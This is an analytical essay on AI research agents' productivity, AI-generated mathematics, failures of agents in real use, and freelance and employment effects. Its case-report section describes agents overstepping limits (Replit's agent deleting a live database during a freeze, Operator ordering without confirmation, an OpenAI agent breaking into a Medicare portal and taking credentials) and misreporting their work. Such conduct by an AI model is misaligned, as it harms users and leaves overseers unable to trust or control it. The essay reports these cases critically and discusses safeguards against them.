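AI companies have far more data on research agents than outsiders do, but they choose what to publish and have an interest in how it looks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

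By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure counts how long agents run, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* also says that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

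The figure on human help is more informative. Over the preceding six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An agent that needs one correction during a day's work can still save most of the day, so the agents could still be very useful. But someone has to watch the agent and know enough to notice when it goes wrong. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for tasks of several days, which are what make its definition of an intern ambitious.

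OpenAI says agents' success rates rose between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether tasks succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. If outcomes are uncertain more often in open-ended work, the published rates mostly describe research that is easier to check. In OpenAI's later data, Ramez Naam saw much slower progress than METR's time horizons would suggest.

The same document gives some evidence of what agents have taken over in research. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical support, and one team stopped holding regular help sessions because so few people came. High-level planning is still a minimal share of what agents write. The number of experiments per researcher was higher in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that it also had much more computing power.

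Anthropic's figures on choosing the next research step are more favourable to agents. According to gentic.news, the company took real research sessions and compared the step a model proposed with the one the human had chosen. Claude Opus 4.5's step was better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's was better 64% of the time in April 2026. This is a real gain, but the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also took many sensible single steps and still failed to notice that the whole direction was hopeless. Anthropic lists recognising a dead end among the things people still do better.

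Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on its hardest open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points. A language model graded those sessions, and the Center for AI Safety's AI judge greatly overrated newer agents, so part of the rise could come from the grading. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent thought Mythos Preview had roughly quadrupled their output. Developers in METR's study got this kind of estimate badly wrong.

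Even accurate figures for single tasks would overstate the effect on research as a whole. If agents make a share s of the work k times faster and leave the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If engineering takes 60% of a project and agents do it ten times faster, the whole project goes about 2.2 times faster. Instant engineering would raise that only to 2.5, a limit described by Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example of this at Anthropic, where Claude produces so much code that the time people have to review it has become the bottleneck.

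### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics seems ideal for an unreliable agent because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a proof that passes is valid even if the agent that wrote it is usually wrong. But Lean doesn't check whether the formal theorem matches the claim in the paper, or whether the result is new or interesting.

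Checking mathematical results is slow without a formal proof. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians challenged AI companies to solve ten unpublished research problems that, according to Scientific American, needed some originality. OpenAI tried all ten problems in the challenge, called First Proof, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the organisers will admit companies to a second round only if they provide access and transparency.

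In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called it a "spectacular solution" in The Washington Post. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions or major progress on ten long-standing problems. According to OpenAI, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, humans prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 but didn't make clear whether that covers all ten or each one. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, took it as the cost of each, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had paid for without getting a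 solution.

In September OpenAI said its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The agents worked for about 88 hours, and formalizing and checking the proof took another 17. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, said the problem had "apparently" been solved but that the proof still needed examination, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

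### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

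This time OpenAI released enough information to roughly estimate how often the model failed. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something publishable on about 9% of them. That success rate would make a personal assistant useless, but it could be extraordinary in mathematics if someone can separate the 9% from the rest without much effort.

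By late November, about 42% of the main mathematical results OpenAI published had a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The others depend on the model's own reasoning and whatever checks OpenAI made.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Errors compound in the same way over a long task. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts to repair proofs, correct claims or clarify assumptions. It says its own audit found these problems. Seventeen out of 722 is a low figure, but it counts only the manuscripts whose faults came to light almost immediately.

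Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects that most of the results are correct or fixable but that some proofs contain errors, which may be serious. He is most worried about the results without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve, which would show other mathematicians where such models are weak.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A specialist still has to work through each of the other six before mathematicians can accept its result.

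The writing makes that harder. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Hector Pasten, in Chile, had a better impression of the papers he saw and thought they cited other people's work more carefully. Both papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were also hard to read, so unclear writing may be a general weakness of research agents.

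Referees face the same imbalance between writing and checking that open-source maintainers do. If a specialist needs 20 hours to referee a manuscript, the whole collection would take about 14,400 hours, or eight years of full-time work, and only a handful of people in the world can referee some of these papers. Formal proofs reduce this burden, but a specialist still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one the paper claims.

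It is also unclear who chose the problems, and OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked. Several mathematicians told the magazine they suspect the model chose some of them, because those questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. If so, agents can choose at least some mathematical questions for themselves. Buzzard's seven out of 30 suggests that many of the questions are of little interest to specialists, whoever chose them.

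### How mathematicians are changing the rules

Mathematicians had begun to organise before the October release. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration arguing that AI companies harm the subject by using solved problems to measure their models (Greek translation in ipaideia.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which takes no payment from AI companies. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public.

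AGMAI surveyed mathematicians, received more than 600 replies and published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, on 29 September 2026. The paper starts from the norm that authors should understand, verify and take responsibility for their own arguments. Agents break this norm because they let someone publish a proof that no person has understood. AGMAI wants companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing time, to supply formal proofs where possible, and to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

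OpenAI followed part of this advice a week later. It published Lean proofs, estimates of computing time, the number of problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. It did not release the model, but says it is working to do so. The advisory group stressed that its involvement was not an endorsement of the results.

The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. The association has more than 1,000 members, according to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*, and offers them two levels of commitment. "Vegetarians" refuse to work with AI companies or to write papers with chatbots, while "vegans" keep AI out of their research altogether. Other mathematicians were delighted, including Michael Douglas of Harvard, who thought the day of the release marked the start of a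 new era for mathematics.

Vanguard's *AI challenges Mathematics by solving the unsolvable* (2026) reports that the Simons Foundation, a major funder of mathematics, has announced a $15 million programme for workshops that assess AI results and set standards for using them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which produce the proofs being assessed, are paying part of the cost.

Later in October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss what their profession should reward. If an agent can prove theorems easily, a candidate's list of theorems becomes a poor guide for hiring. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends changing academic incentives to reflect the shifting value of different kinds of scholarly work, and giving credit for contributions to large collaborations. It also recommends that experts in each subject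 guide the development of shared libraries of formal proofs, which should supplement rather than replace ordinary proofs. The report acknowledges that many of its changes may temporarily add to the workload of faculty, who already have hundreds of manuscripts to read.

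## Case reports of agents failing in use

An agent that can spend money or change a live database may do damage before anyone looks at its work, whereas a faulty proof does little harm until someone reads it. People have described a few such cases of damage by agents in enough detail to follow step by step.

Case reports show what can happen but not how often, because nobody knows how many times people used the same agents without trouble. One deleted database could be one failure in a thousand jobs or one in ten million. The Princeton team's and *ShellBench*'s counts of rule violations are a better guide to frequency, but they cover only test tasks.

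An incident can involve more than one of these failures:

- **Wrong result:** the agent does the job badly.
- **False report:** the agent tells its user that it has succeeded when it hasn't, or misdescribes what it did.
- **Action beyond what was authorized:** the agent does something its user didn't ask for or had forbidden, even if the result is right.

### A shop that sold at a loss

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to choose the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Claudius could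 search the web, keep notes and talk to customers over Slack.

The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that employees talked Claudius into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, far below cost, and that at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Claudius had permission to set prices, so the losses were wrong results rather than unauthorized actions. They were also easy to miss, because discounts are normal in any shop and the problem appears only when someone adds up the accounts.

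For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius a superior, an agent called Seymour Cash that set business goals and approved strategies. The shop then became profitable, and weeks with a loss mostly stopped, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic changed the models and the organisation together, so the profit doesn't show which change helped. Some customers also enjoyed tricking the agent, so an ordinary shop might have lost less in the first phase.

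### Eggs that nobody ordered

Early in 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked OpenAI's Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and his logins for grocery delivery services. Operator bought the eggs and had them delivered. *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database lists the charge as $31.43.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), published when the agent launched, lists "model mistakes" like this one as a specific area of risk. OpenAI required Operator to ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order, but this time it didn't ask.

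OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake, and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". That wording suggests Fowler's egg order wasn't the only case. OpenAI said it had begun adding stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. Fowler could see the appeal of an agent that acts on his behalf, because in the same trials Operator had helped him avoid a misleading price from the cable company Comcast.

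### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission. On the ninth day he found that it had deleted the application's live database, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

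According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), Lemkin said the agent had also made up reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible. But The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier checkpoint and reverses database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent, and someone in his position might spend days rebuilding data they could have restored.

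The agent's apology is the best-known part of the story. When Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the database without permission, it replied that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". This reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model tends to generate an answer that fits a leading question, and this agent had already given false accounts of its work. The fact that the deletion went through is more informative, since it suggests that the freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent, with nothing in the software to block the command.

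Most of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive apologised. The company's fixes included separate databases and safer rollback, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is unusually well documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November 2026. In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model on research questions like those a user might ask. The model lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. One question was about how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics, according to OpenAI's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after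 Australian breaches* (2026).

The agent went well beyond published statistics:

1. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed.
2. It turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal for aggregate figures from Australia's national health insurance scheme, and had trouble finding what it needed.
3. It examined the portal's source code and found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public interface, without a password.
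4. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote a small test file to the server.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the disclosure went badly. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of runs, but the company didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the breach. It emailed an inbox for tips from the public, and staff noticed the message about 36 hours later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but its later statement lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved.

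Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the review followed one of several incidents in 2026 in which AI companies' agents broke into outside systems during testing, and that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Dividing that number by billions of runs wouldn't give a useful failure rate, because many of the runs may have had no access to outside websites and the review may have missed some incidents.

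OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. OpenAI had blamed the delay in notifying them on the time it took to establish the facts, but Kwon said it had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The minister responsible for the portal asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site.

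### Why unauthorized actions matter more as agents improve

In the Medicare case, the agent's answer about skin medicines could have been correct, so someone who checked only the answer could have missed the fault in how the agent got it. Checking for unauthorized actions means reading the record of what the agent did, which can take much longer than reading an answer.

Better agents produce fewer wrong results, but they can also get past more obstacles. A stronger agent may find a way into a locked page that would stop a weaker one. Suppose a weak agent attempts something unauthorized in 1 job out of 100 and succeeds in 5% of those attempts, so it does damage in 1 job out of 2,000. If a stronger agent makes half as many attempts but succeeds in 80% of them, it does damage in 1 job out of 250, eight times as often. People are also likely to give a stronger agent longer jobs and more access,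 so each incident can do more harm.

The evidence on whether better agents overstep more often is mixed. The newest models in the Princeton study broke fewer rules than older ones when they handled airline bookings. But the UK government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An agent with a terminal and a network connection has many more ways to go beyond its task than one limited to the few fixed actions of a booking system.

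On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report its actions accurately, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. These faults are worse in combination, because a user who gets a false account of the work is unlikely to notice that the agent exceeded its instructions.

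The model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, which means stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Training that rewards an agent for finishing difficult tasks could plausibly encourage it both to persist and to exceed its scope, since a failing test and a missing password are both obstacles to finishing. OpenAI said it still had to investigate the cause of the problem. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

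### What the safeguards cost

The simplest safeguard is to tell the agent what not to do. This takes almost no effort, but Lemkin's agent ignored his freeze. The safeguards below don't depend on the agent following instructions, or at least limit the damage when it doesn't, but each makes the agent less useful.

One safeguard is to have the agent work on a copy of the system while a person decides which changes reach the real one. If Replit's agent had only had access to a test database, Lemkin would have lost only test data. But someone has to maintain the copy and transfer the changes. If the copy contains invented records, it may hide faults that appear only with real ones. Using real records instead gives the agent access to private data. For many errands, such as buying groceries, there is no test version to work on.

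Limiting an agent's permissions can prevent some mistakes. An agent can read a database through an account that doesn't allow deletion, or compare grocery prices through an account with no saved payment card. Without a saved card, Operator could have found Fowler's eggs but couldn't have bought them, even if he had wanted it to. Someone has to work out in advance which permissions each job needs, and an agent with too few will keep stopping, which tempts its user to grant everything at once.

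An agent can get around permissions if the software that enforces them has a flaw. Nobody had given OpenAI's agent an account on the Medicare server, but it got in through such a flaw. Cutting off its network access would have prevented this, but the agent needed that access for its job of finding statistics online.

**Confirmation steps** make the agent pause before an important action until a person approves it. This takes away part of the reason for delegating, as Futurism complained in *Then what's the point?* when Operator launched. In the earlier example of a one-hour job, delegating saved 27 minutes. If each approval request takes the user three minutes, including the time to get back to other work, nine requests cancel the saving. A single request before the one step that can't be undone would leave a saving of 24 minutes.

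But the software has to recognise that step. If the model decides when to ask, as Operator seems to have done, it can fail to ask. A scaffold can enforce the pause more reliably when the agent has a separate tool for placing orders. Operator worked by clicking on screenshots, and a scaffold that only passes on clicks has little to distinguish a click on "buy" from any other.

People also stop reading requests that they nearly always approve. At the software company that set out to double its output, the median reviewer approved twice as many changes without comment as before. A second agent can do the approving without taking up human time, as Seymour Cash did for the shop. But it may miss the same things as the first agent. The Center for AI Safety, for example, found that its AI judge accepted work that people rejected.

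**Tested recovery.** Backups and rollback let people undo damage that the other safeguards failed to prevent. A rollback also discards good work done since the last checkpoint. Recovering from a deletion loses half an hour of work on average with hourly checkpoints, and half a day with daily ones. More frequent checkpoints take more storage and can slow the system down.

The test matters because an untested backup may be incomplete. Someone who had practised a rollback would also have had good reason to doubt the agent when it said recovery was impossible. A practice run takes staff time and produces nothing new, so it is easy to put off. Recovery works best for data that stay within one system. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, still need a limit or a confirmation beforehand.

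## Surveys, freelance markets and employment figures

Approval steps, restricted permissions and practice recoveries all take staff time, so a company can use agents widely and still gain little from them. Surveys of companies are consistent with this, though they don't establish the reason. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. In another survey, of nearly 6,000 executives, most firms reported little measurable impact from AI. The Stanford economist Nick Bloom, one of the survey's researchers, described this result in the 2026 workforce index from Upwork (2026), a freelance marketplace he advises.

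An executive asked how AI has affected earnings has to guess what earnings would have been without it. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own tasks, which is easier to estimate. Other influences on a company's profits could also hide a small real gain.

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, an easier question to answer. It changed the wording in November 2025, so a chart spanning that date mixes the effect of the new wording with any real change in use. With the wording unchanged, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*) and the economist Alex Tabarrok (*AI and Employment*). The share is much lower than McKinsey's 40%, partly because most American firms are small.

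Unreliability was the most cited concern in Anthropic's survey of over 80,000 people. This finding is consistent with the results of the repeated tests, but it doesn't show how much work people keep away from AI because AI is unreliable.

### Fewer small freelance jobs

A client who no longer needs a freelancer stops posting jobs, so AI's effects should appear in freelance marketplaces sooner than on company payrolls. The first effects came from chatbots. Researchers followed 92,547 freelance writers on Upwork in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay* reports that the number of writing jobs fell by 2% and monthly earnings by 5.2%, with the most experienced writers losing the most.

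A study of 1.4 million job listings found a much larger change. Between July 2021 and July 2023, demand for easily automated work fell by 21% compared with manual-intensive work, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. This study counted listings, while the first followed work that freelancers received. The 21% is also a relative fall, so growing demand for manual work could explain part of it.

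Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles studied 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They found that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). In those categories, a freelancer's profile, education, job history and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired. The posted hourly rate became more useful, and demand shifted towards cheaper freelancers.

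UCLA Anderson Review explains this result by saying that AI narrows the gap between what skilled and less experienced people can produce, so clients treat them as more interchangeable. But AI also makes it easier to write an impressive profile. If every profile looks good, clients learn less from profiles, even though skill may matter as much as before. This explanation fits profiles better than client ratings, which freelancers can't rewrite.

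Ordinary employers have a similar problem with job applications. The recruitment software company Greenhouse found that applications per job rose from 116 in 2022 to 244 in 2025, while applications per recruiter rose from 146 a year to 746, according to IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026). AI has made applications quicker to write, but that can't explain the whole increase per recruiter, because applications per job only about doubled. Each recruiter must also have been handling about 2.4 times as many jobs.

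More recent counts show which kinds of freelance work are shrinking. The data company Vollna analysed more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025, according to an October 2026 article on the Chinese site Huxiu. The Polish platform Useme analysed nearly 125,000 contracts from the year to September 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu*.

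| Kind of work | Upwork projects posted, 2025 | Useme contracts, year to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | down 32% | down 12% (copywriting) |
| Translation | down 20% | down 14% |
| IT and networking | down 27% | not given |
| Graphic design | not given | up 4% |
| Video | not given | up more than two-thirds |

Postings fell in 11 of the 12 main Upwork categories that Vollna counted. AI probably isn't the only cause, because postings for IT and networking fell by more than those for translation, which language models do well. Upwork may also have lost clients to other platforms or to a weaker economy, and a simple count of postings can't separate these causes.

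Beginners seem to have lost more than others. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings on Upwork fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Most of the entry-level fall was therefore part of the wider decline, but entry-level postings also shrank by about 13% relative to the whole market.

The number of freelance jobs has fallen faster than client spending. Upwork's management told investors that AI had reduced activity on contracts of $500 or less, and in May 2026 the company cut about a quarter of its staff. Yet its transaction volume in the second quarter was only about 4% lower, at $966 million, and spending per active client reached a record, according to IT Business Net. At Useme, the median value of a copywriting contract rose more than 22% as the number of contracts fell.

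If the clients who bought $50 blog posts leave, average spending per client rises even if none of the remaining clients spends more. At Fiverr, another marketplace, annual spending per buyer rose by 12.9% to $373 in the year to September 2026, but the number of buyers fell from 3.3 million to 2.4 million. Multiplying the two figures shows that total spending fell by roughly 18%, from about $1.09 billion to about $895 million, although IT Business Net presents the higher spending per buyer as a sign that the money hasn't vanished.

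### The OpenAI–Upwork study

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study that focuses more on the work AI creates. OpenAI reports that requests for AI have spread to more types of job, that clients combine tasks in new ways, and that AI-related projects are larger.

MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main figures, using data up to April 2026. Its comparisons adjust for the subcategory of work and the month.

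- AI-related postings with a fixed price had budgets about 52% higher than others.
- On hourly postings, the midpoint of the advertised pay range was only 1.5% higher.
- On hourly contracts where the freelancer recorded some work, AI-related jobs took about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

So clients are offering bigger jobs, and hourly pay is about the same. The budgets and hours come from different contracts, so dividing one by the other gives a small pay rise that isn't reliable.

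By contrast, Upwork's own index, published in July, reports that freelancers doing AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't. Both results can be right, because AI jobs may be more common in better-paid fields. Suppose programmers earn $60 an hour and writers $30, whether or not a job involves AI. If programmers do four in five of the AI jobs but only one in three of the others, the average AI job pays $54 an hour and the average other job $40. AI work then appears to pay 35% more, though nobody earns more by taking it. The joint study compares jobs within a subcategory, which removes most of this effect. Upwork's press release mentions no such adjustment.

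Even the adjusted figures don't show that AI made any project bigger, because clients who ask for AI may be larger companies with larger projects. Many AI-related jobs also involve building something with AI, such as a customer support assistant. When a client uses ChatGPT instead of hiring a copywriter, the client posts no job, so the size of the AI-related jobs can't be used to estimate how many other jobs have disappeared.

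Both companies benefit from the idea that AI makes freelancers more valuable. Upwork earns money when clients hire people, and OpenAI would like to be seen creating work as well as replacing it. They are also business partners. Upwork's assistant Uma uses OpenAI models, and ChatGPT users can look for freelancers through an Upwork app, described in HRTech Cube's *Upwork’s Work Marketplace Comes to ChatGPT*. These interests may affect which figures the companies emphasise, though they don't make the figures wrong. Upwork's admission to investors that AI had reduced business from small contracts is more persuasive because it ran against the company's interest.

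Upwork's July index also suggests that much AI work will not stay well paid. The number of new contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell 13%.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Freelancers are a small part of the workforce. The most detailed evidence on employees comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a payroll company. Its main sample contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month, at firms that appear in the records throughout the period from January 2021 to June 2026.

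One study sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could plausibly do, using ratings that GPT-4 helped to produce. It then compares employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

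Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed jobs grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore find no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI didn't become more likely to leave or lose them, and base pay hardly changed. The gap remains when the researchers leave out computer occupations, so it extends well beyond the junior software engineers in *AI 2027*'s forecast.

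The 19% figure is not directly comparable with the 13% and 16% reported in earlier versions of the study. Those came from a regression that adjusted for events at each firm, while the 19% is a simple comparison. By the simple measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

The comparison relies on more and less exposed jobs being alike in everything else that affected young people after 2022, but they aren't. The researchers adjust for several of the differences to test their effect. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in the data since 2018.

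| Adjusted for | Shortfall in employment growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, but they explain almost none of the gap. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the remaining 8 points could be due to chance.

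It is hard to say which row is more accurate. The smaller figure is better if the pandemic damaged students' education and employers became warier of new graduates, because the graduate share is then a rival explanation. But AI may be good at the textbook knowledge that a degree provides, in which case adjusting for graduates removes part of AI's effect. The researchers treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

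Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic. They rose about 13 points relative to other jobs by mid-2020 and have since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, which had been undone by late 2022. The other 17 points came later and are harder to explain as a return to normal.

The pattern is much weaker in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a government survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than the typical firm, and the main sample leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period. Some young people may have found work at new, small companies instead. The 19% figure therefore applies only to the firms in the sample, and the national figure may be a good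 deal lower.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that researchers have been blaming AI for a fall in junior hiring that came from remote work. Junior employees who learn by sitting near experienced colleagues are less useful to a remote team, so firms might hire fewer of them. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with, so an effect of remote work can be mistaken for an effect of AI.

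The study uses records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, for 2017 to 2025. Taken alone, AI exposure predicts that the junior share of new hires will fall about 5 percentage points more in a highly exposed occupation than in one two standard deviations less exposed. Remote work taken alone predicts a fall of the same size. When both are in the same regression, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply, often until it is indistinguishable from zero.

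The timing gives them some support. According to forklightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the junior share of new hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, so AI can't have caused that part of the fall.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work for the adjustment in the table above, which reduced their gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. When they applied the other study's method to the payroll data as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted less junior hiring. They conclude that the disagreement probably comes from the data.

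The payroll study uses records from American firms, while Lambert and Schindler use job advertisements and the professional profiles that people post online. Lambert and Schindler define a junior hire by the seniority of the role, whereas the payroll study uses age, so a 40-year-old who changes career and starts at the bottom counts as junior only in Lambert and Schindler's data. The junior share of hires can also fall when firms hire as many juniors as before but a larger number of senior people.

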